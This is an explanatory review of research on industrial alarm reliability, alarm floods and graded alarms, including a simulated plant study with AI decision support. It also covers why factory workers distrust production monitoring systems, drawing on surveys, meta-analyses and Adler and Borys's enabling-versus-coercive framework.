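The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment. Even when 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored nearly all of them. People in that group made the most accurate decisions about alarms because they checked almost everything. Their accuracy was 98%, compared with 87% in the group whose alarms were 90% true.

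This left them less time for ordering. The groups in which half or fewer of the alarms were true placed about 61 orders on average, down from 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", and the scoring supports that description. When 10% of alarms are true, checking one instead of ignoring it gains an average of 0.4 points. Eight seconds of ordering was worth roughly 1.1 points at the rate people placed orders in the first experiment.

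People also treated the two kinds of error differently. Those whose alarms were 90% true mostly accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, while those whose alarms were 10% true faced the same risk of letting a bad one through and checked to avoid it. Perhaps they were thinking about the consequences of a bad batch in a real chemical plant, where their caution would often be right. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may feel better about wrongly following an alarm than about wrongly ignoring one.

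Participants checked alarms only slightly less often when checking took longer, but the extra task brought back the cry-wolf effect. In the fourth experiment, when only 10% of alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and three of the twelve ignored more than 90%. Giving operators the underlying data may therefore help little if they have no time to look at it. When 30% of alarms were true, however, participants with the extra task still checked most of them.

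Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from operators when nobody can check an alarm. If most alarms are true, the plant could automate the response, since people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. If most are false but missing a true one would be disastrous, the plant should require operators to respond to every alarm, as pilots must with collision warnings. Automating the response is sensible only where needless responses cause little disruption. In the experiment, a response took a couple of mouse clicks, but stopping a paper machine can mean hours of lost production.

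### When to trust the silence

In theory, false alarms should affect only how people respond to alarms, and missed faults should affect only how much they trust the absence of an alarm. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. When participants had no way to check, they all took no action when the light was green, as long as green lights were right at least 86% of the time, however many of the red lights were false. Other studies have found that false alarms can also make people less willing to trust the absence of an alarm, so the two effects may not be fully separate.

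A few misses can make people check much more often. In the second experiment, people whose green lights were wrong 2% of the time never checked them, while those whose green lights were wrong 7% of the time checked about 40% of them. With the extra task, the 40% fell to about 9%.

Onnasch and colleagues studied alarms that missed some faults but never sounded falsely. Sixty-five students watched engine gauges while doing two other tasks, either without alarms or with alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults. Every group with alarms handled the gauges better than the group without. However, the 69% group had to pay more attention to the gauges, and one of their other tasks suffered. An alarm helps little if the operator has to watch the gauges anyway. These results roughly fit Wickens and Dixon's earlier analysis of 22 studies, which found that aids less than about 70% reliable can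 be worse than no aid.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm hides useful information because it shows the same red light whether a vibration score is just over the limit or far above it. A graded alarm separates the two cases, for example with a yellow light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. Some AI systems similarly attach a confidence rating to their advice.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared the two kinds of alarm system in the same simulated plant, with 44 students who could not check the alarms. Each version flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 30 of the 100 were bad. The versions differed only in how they graded the flags.

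| System | Flag | Share that were true | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two grades | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three grades | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three grades | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with three. They ignored slightly more flags in total, but chose better ones to ignore. If they could not tell true flags from false ones of the same color, the averages imply that needless repairs fell from about 22 with the ordinary alarm to 10 with two grades and 9 with three, while the number of flagged bad containers they let through fell from about 13 to 12 and 9. The experiment found no measurable difference in misses, so grading mainly reduced needless repairs.

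The third grade may have helped because students repaired most red and amber containers and almost no yellow ones, as if they had an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that such an alarm might have worked just as well.

In another experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey combined graded alarms with access to the underlying data (*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*). Grading increased trust and improved performance on both the alarm task and the other task participants were doing at the same time. Being able to check the data improved decisions with either kind of alarm, but it hurt performance on the other task only when the alarms were ungraded. Participants did best with graded alarms they could check. The grades probably helped them check only the alarms that needed checking.

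Not every study favors grading. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots warnings about nearby aircraft and found no benefit from three levels over two. As with ordinary alarms, the chance that a graded warning is correct also depends on the base rate of faults. If an amber light means a 50% chance of a fault on an old machine, it will mean a much lower chance on a new one, which fails less often, unless engineers adjust it.

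### Alarm floods

The cost rule applies to one alarm at a time, but a serious upset can set off dozens. If a reactor loses its cooling water, temperatures, pressures and flows all over the plant may cross their limits within minutes. All of those alarms may be true, so this problem differs from that of false alarms. The operator cannot deal with them all and has to ignore some to act on the others.

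The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage effectively, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes.

Two documents shape most of the industry's practice. The first is Publication 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first published in 1999 and that is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The second is the standard ISA-18.2, published in 2009. One of the standard's main principles is that every alarm must require a response (Siemens, 2021). If the operator can safely do nothing, it should not be an alarm. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need a defined response to each alarm and enough time to carry it out.

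Real plants have often fallen far short. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) sets the association's recommended limits beside typical figures from three industries.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

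The power industry's peak amounts to an alarm every 1.7 seconds, which leaves operators no time to read most of them, let alone check them. These figures are 15 years old, and many plants have probably improved since. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives more recent targets. A system should be in flood less than 1% of the time, though even 1% is more than three days a year, and action is needed above 5%.

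The recommended average of 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes. If each took half an hour to check, as the bearing alarm did, checking a day's alarms would take 72 hours. A control room can meet the target and still have too many alarms if each one requires a long investigation.

Alarm rates also don't measure how many alarms are true. A plant could meet every target by raising its thresholds so high that it misses serious faults. The targets help protect the operator's attention, but a plant also needs to record how many of its alarms were true and how many faults occurred without an alarm.

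### An experiment with a flood

The usual remedy for alarm floods is rationalization, in which engineers review the alarms, remove those that need no action and rank the rest. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this and two newer kinds of help in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23, and analyzed the results of 87.

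The first group had the full set of alarms and its procedures on paper. The second had rationalized alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had both of these and an AI support system. According to *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the AI detects a fault using a model built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, then recommends steps and specific settings suited to the current situation.

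Each participant faced three problems. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while regulating a pump. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. They could not repair the fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes until a colleague in the plant could fix it.

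Comparing each group with the one before it gives the effect of each addition:

| Addition | Pressure control failure | Nitrogen supply failure | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalized alarms | Fewer alarms | No measurable change | Fewer failures and longer control, but less accurate settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | Fewer poor results, but also fewer excellent ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
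| AI support | Faster recovery and fewer alarms | Faster recovery, more accurate settings and fewer alarms | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI helped most when there was one fault and a clear way to recover. It probably reduced the number of alarms because people fixed the fault before it set off others. During the flood, neither the AI nor the on-screen procedures measurably changed the failure rate.

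Rationalization was the only addition that did (p = 0.034). That result is fairly weak, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. There is stronger evidence that the second group kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Oddly, rationalization did not measurably reduce the number of alarms during the flood. It may have helped by making the important alarms easier to find.

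Amazu and colleagues go further and conclude that rationalized alarms with paper procedures worked best in the flood, but their two statistical models give conflicting results. One estimates the chance of success for the four groups, in order, at 22%, 52%, 36% and 31%, and the other at 31%, 38%, 43% and 45%. The group with the full set of alarms comes last in both, but the other three rank in opposite orders. The study therefore gives no good reason to go back to paper procedures.

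The study also cannot show whether AI support could make up for a badly designed alarm system, because everyone who had the AI also had rationalized alarms. An experienced operator might have done better than the students in any group by recognizing which alarms were only consequences of the cooling fault and could safely wait.

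## Why do workers distrust systems that record production?

Operators judge an alarm mostly by whether it is true. With a production monitoring system, they also consider who will read the records and how they might be used. They may distrust the system because its numbers are wrong or misleading, or they may distrust the employer and managers who use it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an operator would still object if every number were right.

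| Reason for distrust | Distrust of | Would accurate numbers settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers, or numbers without context | Mainly the system | Partly, because an accurate number can still mislead |
| Loss of hands-on knowledge | Both | Partly, because the operator still loses a skill |
| Extra data entry without benefit | Mainly the owner | No |
| Fear of discipline | The owner | No, and they could make it worse |
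| Fear of higher targets or job loss | The owner | No, and they could make it worse |

### Numbers that are wrong or lack context

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-year test of AI assistants in two European detergent factories. The assistants collected operators' solutions to production problems and offered them to colleagues. Forty people took part, mostly operators and managers.

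Several operators said the factory's existing tracking system measured production speed inaccurately and sometimes went offline. They gave this as a reason for ignoring its statistics and not reporting its problems. When a manager asked why a shift had produced so little, operators would reply that the data were wrong.

The workers may well have been right that the figures were wrong, but the complaint was also useful to them, because a manager can't easily hold a crew to a figure that nobody believes. Kernan Freire and colleagues warn that operators may resist systems that give managers more accurate information. Some objections may therefore remain after a plant replaces its faulty sensors.

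Accurate numbers can mislead too. Suppose a paper machine stops for 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift, including 30 minutes waiting for pulp from another department. The record correctly shows 10% downtime, but the crew was responsible for less than 4%. If the system has no code for "no pulp", a manager who compares crews will blame this one for the other department's delay. Similarly, the detergent lines switched between more than a hundred products, some of which foamed and had to run slowly, so a crew's average speed depended partly on what it had to make.

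### From handling pulp to reading a screen

Zuboff's field studies for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) included pulp and paper mills that were moving to computer control. Operators there had worked close to the equipment and judged the process with their senses, for instance by feeling the pulp. After the change, they sat in a control room and followed the process as numbers and symbols on a screen.

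Many of the operators doubted what the screens showed. When a display showed that a valve had closed, they had to trust it because they could no longer see the valve, and some wanted to go out and look. Zuboff attributed this partly to a change in the skills the job required. Operators had learned the old, physical skills by doing the work and often could not put them into words. The new skills involved reasoning about a process from data alone, and even a veteran who had mastered the old skills could be a beginner at this.

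The doubts came partly from inexperience, but they were also reasonable, because instruments do fail. Operators in a control room also lose the independent check that Zuboff's boiler operator had relied on, perhaps gradually, as they spend less time near the machines.

Zuboff also distinguished between two uses of the same technology. Computers can automate work by taking over tasks from people. They also produce information about those tasks, such as a record of every temperature, flow and adjustment, and she coined the word "informate" for this. A mill with automatic moisture control could use it only to run the machine with fewer people, or it could show the crew how steam, speed and moisture had moved together before each break in the sheet, so that they understood the process better. Zuboff thought that managers often chose the first use and so wasted much of the technology's value.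 But the second also carries a risk for workers, because the same records let managers review what each crew did.

Resentment at losing a skill is closer to distrust of the owner, who decided that the skill was no longer needed, than to distrust of the system, such as doubting a reading. In a March 2026 survey of 665 metalworkers in Türkiye, 22% said that on-screen instructions had devalued their craft skill, according to *Türkiye* (2026), an article by IndustriALL, a global union federation whose Turkish affiliate published the survey.

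Managers at the detergent factories wanted every operator to follow a single best practice. Some experienced operators objected that the right settings depended on the product and the state of the line, and they took pride in methods they had worked out themselves. Managers suspected a few of them of withholding knowledge to protect their position. Both sides could be right, since an operator can have a method that is hard to teach and also be glad that others can't easily learn it.

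### Data entry that helps somebody else

At the detergent factories, some operators said that running the line left no time for reports, but managers often saw operators idle and thought they were lazy. Managers wanted detailed descriptions of each problem, while operators wanted to enter as little as possible.

Good records would have been useful. One manager said the factory lost a few hours every week on problems that somebody had already solved. But the crew that records a fix gets little of the benefit. Suppose recording a fix takes five minutes and saves half an hour the next time the fault occurs. If five crews share the line, the crew that wrote the record has a one-in-five chance of being on shift when that happens. It spends five minutes and saves six on average, while the factory saves 30. The crew probably gains even less than that, because it is the crew most likely to remember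 the fix without the record.

Operators who expect others to contribute may still think this is a fair exchange, but these operators had reason to doubt it. Several said that management introduced new tools without fully committing to them. The standard working instructions dated from about 2003, and the factory had once bought tablets for documentation, but nobody adopted them. This is mostly distrust of the owner. The operators expected to put in the work and then see the project abandoned, rather than to be punished.

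### Fear of discipline

Most of the detergent operators worried that managers would watch them and judge their work unfairly. Yet most also agreed to let the researchers collect sensitive data, including their location on the line, if managers could not see it. This condition did not make the data more accurate, so their agreement is good evidence that the problem was managers' access to the data.

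Privacy assurances don't convince every worker. A location system at one factory recorded people only as anonymous stick figures, nobody employed there could open the data, and the workers' council had approved the system. An operator still put a sticker over a camera, and the researchers switched the system off.

In the Turkish survey, 24% of workers said they received a performance score, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly one worker in six overall, said it affected their pay, bonus or continued employment. Another 18% said they had no way to contest or correct a decision by the system, and 56% did not know how the systems assessing them reached their decisions. In addition, 21% said that monitoring their employers presented as a safety measure really tracked how much they worked.

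Stress in that survey depended more on the kind of monitoring than on how many systems a workplace had. On a five-point scale, it averaged 2.72 among workers with handheld devices that assigned and timed their individual jobs, compared with 2.43 among those without. The gap was similar for cameras, but there was none for turnstiles and attendance systems. These gaps are modest. The union also has an interest in the subject because it bargains over monitoring, but it would be unlikely to stress that the number of systems made almost no difference if it only wanted evidence for its side.

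A larger survey also supports this. In 2022 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 5,000 manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries. Its report *AI and work* found that among manufacturing workers whose employers used AI to collect data about them or their work, 56% felt more pressure to perform, 54% worried that their employer was collecting too much data, and 51% feared that the data would lead to decisions biased against them.

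### Fear of higher targets and lost jobs

If a crew shows that it can run a line 5% faster, managers may make that speed the new target. The crew then has a reason to dislike a system that records its best shifts, however accurate it is.

Fear of targets may have affected how the detergent operators received the AI assistants. Managers had noticed that some operators ran the lines much faster than others, and one version of the assistant advised operators to change speed, partly by comparing the current speed with the highest on record for that product. Operators who were comfortable at a lower, steadier speed saw little point in sharing knowledge about tuning the machines, though one operator did want to know how colleagues had reached higher speeds. Everyone agreed that sharing fixes for breakdowns was useful, and the researchers ended up concentrating on those. Fear of targets was probably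 only part of the reason for this difference, because tuning is also harder to describe than a repair.

A third of the Turkish metalworkers said that pressure to work faster had forced them to break safety rules, and 14% said that their risk of dismissal had gone up since the systems arrived.

Workers also fear losing their jobs to the technology itself. This fear concerns AI more than production records, but plants can use those records to train AI. *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them* (Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week study in which 85 frontline workers in Australia, Britain and the United States kept video diaries. It reports that workers deeply distrusted both the tools and the employers introducing them. More than three-quarters were dissatisfied with their training, and many were unsure whether they would have a place in the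 factory of the future. Workers also feared that the more they worked with AI, the more likely they were to lose their jobs.

The diary study is unpublished internal research by the consultancy Accenture, so outsiders can't check how the firm chose the workers or quotations. Accenture also sells advice on the problems the study describes. The study is reasonable evidence that such worries exist in several industries but poor evidence of how common they are.

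The article also describes a consumer goods company that captured the adjustments operators made by feel in a powder process and built them into software that recommends settings. Countryman and colleagues present this as a success, and it may have made the product more consistent. But workers might worry about such a system because operators who explain their adjustments become easier to replace.

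DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that about 20% of the manufacturing and finance workers in the 2022 survey were very or extremely worried about losing their jobs within ten years. In a new round of surveys in 2026, few firms said that AI had played a major role in job cuts, and most did not expect it to lead to cuts soon. Workers' concerns remained substantial, according to the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*. The workers aren't necessarily mistaken, because they have to think about the rest of their careers, and employers who expect no cuts soon may still make them.

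### Why employers record work, and why some workers want them to

Employers have ordinary reasons for collecting production data. Mill managers need to know which stops waste the most time to decide what to repair first. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, list the usual reasons for monitoring employees: keeping up productivity, protecting company interests and secrets, avoiding legal liability, and keeping workers safe or helping them develop. Supporters also argue that monitoring makes evaluation fairer. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, similarly argue that software that takes over parts of a manager's job could make decisions more consistent and objective, but they also note growing evidence that it can harm workers.

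Siegel, König and Jörg point out in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* that monitoring may come built into a machine or a software package. A plant can therefore start monitoring workers without anyone having decided to. It might buy a packing machine for its speed and discover later that the machine logs every stop for each operator. If managers can't explain what the log is for, workers have to guess, and they may well assume the worst.

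Some workers want more recording. One detergent operator didn't object to cameras and would have preferred management to buy enough to cover the whole line "instead of half-measures". Records can also protect workers. A time clock may be useful to someone who wants credit for staying late, even if it is a nuisance to people who arrive late. A crew wrongly blamed for a stop can use the log to show that the pulp had run out.

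Workers in the OECD's 2022 survey were also mostly positive about AI's effect on their own work. About 80% of those in manufacturing said it had improved their performance, according to DIGIT. A worker can find the tool helpful and still fear what the employer might do with the data it collects.

### Effects on stress, satisfaction and performance

Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, have examined electronic monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) drew on 73 samples with 17,512 people, and Siegel and colleagues (2022) used 70 samples. Both expressed the results as correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show the statistical uncertainty in each average.

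| Outcome of monitoring | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |

Monitoring has a real but small effect on stress. With correlations of 0.11 and 0.19, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% and 61% of the time, respectively. If monitoring made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

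Neither analysis found a clear overall gain in performance, even though that is one of the main reasons employers give for monitoring. The 2020 analysis found a small gain only in how well people did their assigned tasks (0.11). The later journal version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), concluded that there was no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as wasting time or resources, among monitored workers (0.09).

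These averages are weak evidence about any one plant. Performance results varied widely in the 2020 analysis, so monitoring may help in some places and do harm in others. Few of the studies involved tasks similar to factory work. Many of the workplace studies took place in call centers, and in one laboratory study undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (0.00) but a link of 0.16 in workplaces. Perhaps monitoring is harmful only when it continues for much longer than a laboratory session. Employers may also monitor stressful jobs more closely, which most workplace studies can't rule out because they only compared people who already had different amounts of monitoring. The laboratory studies avoid that problem, but they can't show what happens when pay or a job depends on the numbers.

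### Whether purpose and openness help

Ravid and colleagues also grouped studies by the reason people were given for the monitoring. In their results, "attitudes" includes satisfaction, commitment and whether people felt fairly treated.

| Stated purpose | Attitudes | Task performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Administration or safety | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16* |
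| Training and development | 0.20* | Too few studies | No studies |
| None given | −0.27* | −0.05* | 0.19 |

The asterisks mark results whose confidence interval includes zero. People seem to resent monitoring less when it is used for safety or administration than when it is used to judge them, though the figure for attitudes to safety and administrative monitoring comes from only three samples. Monitoring without a stated purpose brought no measurable gain in performance. Stress differed little between purposes. Giving workers a good reason for monitoring may therefore make them more willing to accept it without reducing their stress.

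Hertel-Fernandez (2024) found a much stronger pattern in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, a survey of 1,273 US workers for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Among those who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to discipline workers, 57% said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. He found no link with unsafe speed or injuries when workers thought monitoring was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance.

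Workers had mixed views about what the monitoring was for. About 42% thought it protected health and safety, 36% that it helped workers improve, and 31% that it served to discipline them. Union members were more likely than other workers to report monitoring (85% against 64%), but also more likely to see it as protecting safety (65% against 37%). Unions may have negotiated better uses for the monitoring, or may just have explained it to their members.

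The survey is correlational, so it can't show that disciplinary monitoring causes the harm. The differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for the characteristics of workers and workplaces, but harsh supervisors could still explain them. A harsh supervisor may lead a worker both to work too fast and to assume that any monitoring is there to punish people. In that case, giving the software a less punitive stated purpose would achieve little.

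A survey of blue-collar workers at 29 organizations in German industry gives some support to this doubt. Siegel and colleagues found that more extensive monitoring went with more stress. They did not find that the link was weaker where workers saw the monitoring as a way to help them develop, where team leaders consulted them or where the works council had influence, although they had expected all three effects. The survey is closer to factory work than most of the research in the meta-analyses, but such effects are hard to detect with only a few hundred people.

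Openness about monitoring means telling workers what the employer records, how and why, but not necessarily giving them the records. Ravid and colleagues found that more open monitoring was associated with better attitudes overall (0.24), a stronger sense of fairness (0.22) and higher satisfaction (0.38, from only four samples). The link with performance was too weak to confirm, and only two studies had looked at stress.

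Explaining monitoring to workers may not make them more comfortable with it. In the Turkish survey, 61% of workers wanted their union to find out what data employers collected and explain it to them. Yet Ferit Serkan Öngel, who wrote the survey report, concluded that understanding a system changed how strongly workers felt the monitoring but did not ease it. Someone who learns that a score affects their bonus has good reason to worry more. Explaining the score is still worthwhile because a worker who knows how it works can challenge a wrong one.

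Showing workers their own results could add to the pressure on them. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Its correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without. The figures with and without feedback come from different studies, and some of the feedback may have been little more than a score set against a target. Operators who can use the data to find out why a machine keeps stopping might react differently.

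## What changes when operators can see the data their managers see?

A crew that sees only its own score may worry about it but can do little else with it. If the crew can also see the records behind the score, it can look for the cause of a stop, correct a wrong entry and dispute a judgment based on that entry. Managers can still see just as much about the crew as before.

### Enabling and coercive systems

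*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) tries to explain why some studies found that formal procedures left workers stressed and alienated, while others found that they made work clearer and more satisfying. It argues that researchers had looked at how many procedures a workplace had and neglected what kind they were. It distinguishes enabling procedures, which help people master their work, from coercive ones, which are meant to force effort and compliance out of people whom managers don't trust.

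The distinction comes from equipment design, so it transfers easily to production monitoring. One example is the photocopier. During the 1970s, Xerox's copiers became so complicated that users often walked away from a paper jam. Xerox redesigned the machines so that users could see how the parts worked and clear a jam themselves, rather than keep trying to build a copier that never jammed. Each jam then mattered much less, even if paper jammed as often as before.

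Adler and Borys identify four features that separate the two kinds of design. Applied to the production monitoring system in a paper mill, they might look like this:

| Feature | Enabling version | Coercive version |
|---|---|---|
| Repair: users can fix problems themselves | The crew can correct a wrong stop code | Only an engineer can change the record |
| Internal transparency: users can see how their own part works | The crew can see how the system calculates downtime, and how today compares with past runs | The crew sees only that it has missed the target |
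| Global transparency: users can see the wider process | The crew can see that the pulp supply has failed | The crew sees only its own machine |
| Flexibility: users can adapt the system | The crew can add a code for "no pulp" | The list of codes is fixed |

Data access mainly provides the two kinds of transparency. A crew could have both and still be unable to correct an error it found. Adler and Borys describe a company where engineers wrote the procedures and employees had to sign them. The employees could read every instruction, but they were not given the reasons for it, and one worker complained that "it's not like we get to discuss it with them." Employees quietly worked around the procedures.

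Letting operators fix problems themselves may matter for honesty as well as convenience. In many machine shops of the time, managers locked the control panels so that machinists could not change the programs, and a machinist with a problem had to call a technician. Adler and Borys argue that workers in this position distrust management in return, stop suggesting improvements and begin to welcome breakdowns as a rest. If they are right, a locked system will cause some of the stoppages it records.

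Flexibility similarly affects the quality of the records. At another company, engineers under time pressure secretly skipped steps in the procedure for changing a product's design. A task force found that they could safely skip some of those steps, so it wrote four versions of the procedure with guidance on when to use each. The engineers no longer had to hide their shortcuts. A mill could adapt its stop codes in the same way, because if crews enter "sheet break" for everything, the list may lack the codes they need.

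### Targets and past runs

Adler and Borys write that enabling systems give people measures that let them compare their performance with historical standards. A target can't provide that comparison because it usually doesn't account for what the crew is making.

A crew that relies on a fixed target can end up looking for a problem on the wrong day. Suppose a mill allows two sheet breaks per shift, and a crew making a heavy grade of paper has four. The crew has missed the target, but if the last ten shifts on that grade had between three and six breaks, the machine is behaving normally and the crew has no reason to change anything. The next day, the crew makes a light grade and has two breaks. That meets the target, but if none of the last ten shifts on the light grade had more than one, something may be starting to go wrong.

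Past runs can mislead operators too. If a worn felt has caused four breaks a shift for a year, four will look normal in the history. To tell a stable process from a long-neglected fault, the crew also needs to know what changed between runs, such as the pulp or the machine speed.

Managers can also turn past performance into a target. A record speed, like those in the detergent factories' assistant, helps a crew see what is possible, but it is threatening if the crew expects management to demand that speed every day.

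### How much of the plant to show

Adler and Borys discuss some computer-controlled factories where supervisors could see the whole process from a control room but operators could see data only on their own machines. They compare this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which a warden can watch every prisoner without being seen. In other factories, operators anywhere on the line could look up production and quality data for any station.

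Operators who can see the wider data their managers see can settle arguments that they couldn't settle with their own crew's data. For example, a paper crew may need the pulp department's records to show that a stop began there.

Showing the pulp crew's stoppages on the paper crew's screen also makes the pulp crew more visible. The pulp crew may object for the same reasons that the paper crew objects to managers seeing its own stoppages. Giving one group of workers global transparency often increases worker visibility for another group. A plant can reduce the conflict by showing that the pulp supply failed at 10:15 without showing who was on shift.

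More data is not always more useful, either. Adler and Borys warn against overloading users, and for this reason consider "transparency" a slightly misleading image. They recommend layers, with everyday information in front and details available on demand. An operator with access to 200 sensor readings may not have time to find the bad one, much as students with an extra task stopped checking doubtful alarms.

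### The same record as a tool and a weapon

Two plants can use the same measurement for opposite purposes. In traditional factories, engineers used handbooks to work out how a job should be done and how long it should take. Foremen often let workers ignore the method because it didn't suit real conditions, but managers still used the time limit to expose slow workers. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, workers timed themselves and worked with supervisors to find the best way to do each job. The plant treated a departure from the agreed method as a sign that either the worker needed training or the method needed changing.

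A system can also move from one use to the other without any change in its software. Adler and Borys studied a company that built a tracking system to make design changes easier to follow. After several months, some managers under pressure to speed up the changes began using it to push their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager, fearing that people would start gaming the system, insisted that such procedures be "used as tools, not weapons."

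An operator can find the screen accurate, well designed and useful, but cannot tell from it how a manager will use the records next year. This is the main weakness of data access as a remedy for distrust. Adler and Borys accept that features alone are not enough. Their list of conditions that support enabling systems includes some job security, a voice for employees, and the absence of basic conflict between workers and management.

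Critics could go further and say that workers and employers want such different things that the enabling type is an illusion. Adler and Borys partly concede this, writing that the enabling type is unavailable when the organization's goals diverge from those of its employees. But employers and workers can agree on one subject and differ on another, as they did over repairs and speed in the detergent factories, so a single monitoring system might be enabling for repairs and coercive for speed.

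The theory rests mostly on case studies and earlier research, and it predicts how people will feel about a system, not whether they will rely on it at the right times. An operator who likes a well-designed system may still believe its numbers when a sensor fails. Internal transparency could help prevent this if it shows where each number comes from.

### The supplier's part

When a plant buys monitoring software, the supplier designs the screens. It may know the managers who buy the product much better than the operators who use it. Jenna Myers studied how this affects workers by following one production monitoring system for 31 months. Her doctoral thesis, *Talking Shop* (Myers, 2021), looks closely at the system's use in one small manufacturing firm.

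The supplier first developed the product from the top down, then switched to a user-centered approach. Myers found that the switch changed the roles of workers, managers and the supplier's representatives, which affected workers' voice and involvement in the design. The firm's workers could therefore gain or lose influence because of a decision the supplier made.

In a later article on the same technology, *Triadic Technology Configuration* (Myers, 2024), she traced whether the supplier resolved the issues that workers and managers at a customer firm had raised. Relations between workers and managers explained only some of the outcomes. To explain the rest, she had to include the supplier's technologists, who had their own interests, values, and economic ties to users. The fuller account explained every outcome, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems because Myers developed the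 account from the same firm.

Outside designers can help because operators and managers often want different things from the same data. In a mill, managers might ask for a ranking of crews and operators for a longer history of each roll. If the supplier hears only from managers, it will probably build the ranking and leave out the history, even if nobody at the mill objects to including it.

Myers (2023), in *When Big Brother is Benevolent*, examined how developers handled such differences across many customers. The developers needed managers to keep accepting the product, so they looked for common ground while building workers' preferences into prototypes. When some managers pushed back, for instance in firms with less progressive cultures, the developers limited their influence and released new features anyway. A crew in a strict plant might get a feature that its own managers would not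 have requested, because crews elsewhere had found it useful.

Cloud-based monitoring software comes from an outside supplier, but the supplier can keep changing it after installation in response to what users ask for. This complicates a contrast that Adler and Borys drew in 1996. They thought that suppliers designed equipment for a generic user, while companies usually developed their own procedures to suit local conditions.

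Adler and Borys also argued that involving users in design can improve a system technically and make users more willing to accept it. They cited a review of more than 200 books on equipment design, half of them textbooks for American engineering courses, that found no discussion of the possible advantages of user involvement. Myers's studies support the view that the design process matters, and suggest that someone outside the plant may control it.

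Workers can't count on a sympathetic supplier, however. According to Myers's thesis, some developers had to work to change their own company's beliefs about what the technology was for before the company gave more attention to machine operators' jobs. A supplier with different staff might have kept to the managers' wishes.

Even useful features may not reach operators. The supplier created online training for new features with help from users, but it did not serve everyone equally, and frontline workers faced particular barriers. This may be partly because a manager can watch a lesson at a desk, while an operator may have to leave a running machine. Even if a plant gave both the same access, only the managers might know how to use it.

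Suppliers cannot control what a manager says in a disciplinary meeting. Moro, Rinaldini and colleagues (2019) studied leading firms in Italy's "Motor Valley" and found that new factory technologies could combine several forms of control, making "Big Brother" surveillance technically possible, but that whether a firm used them that way depended on the organization. This fits reasonably well with Myers's research, in that the supplier helps decide which data operators can see, while the employer decides what happens to operators because of that data.

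Myers's research is better evidence about who shapes a system than about whether operators rely on it well. It covers one technology, and its published summaries don't compare how operators relied on the system before and after they gained influence over its design. Operators might have come to like the system more without getting better at noticing when its numbers were wrong.

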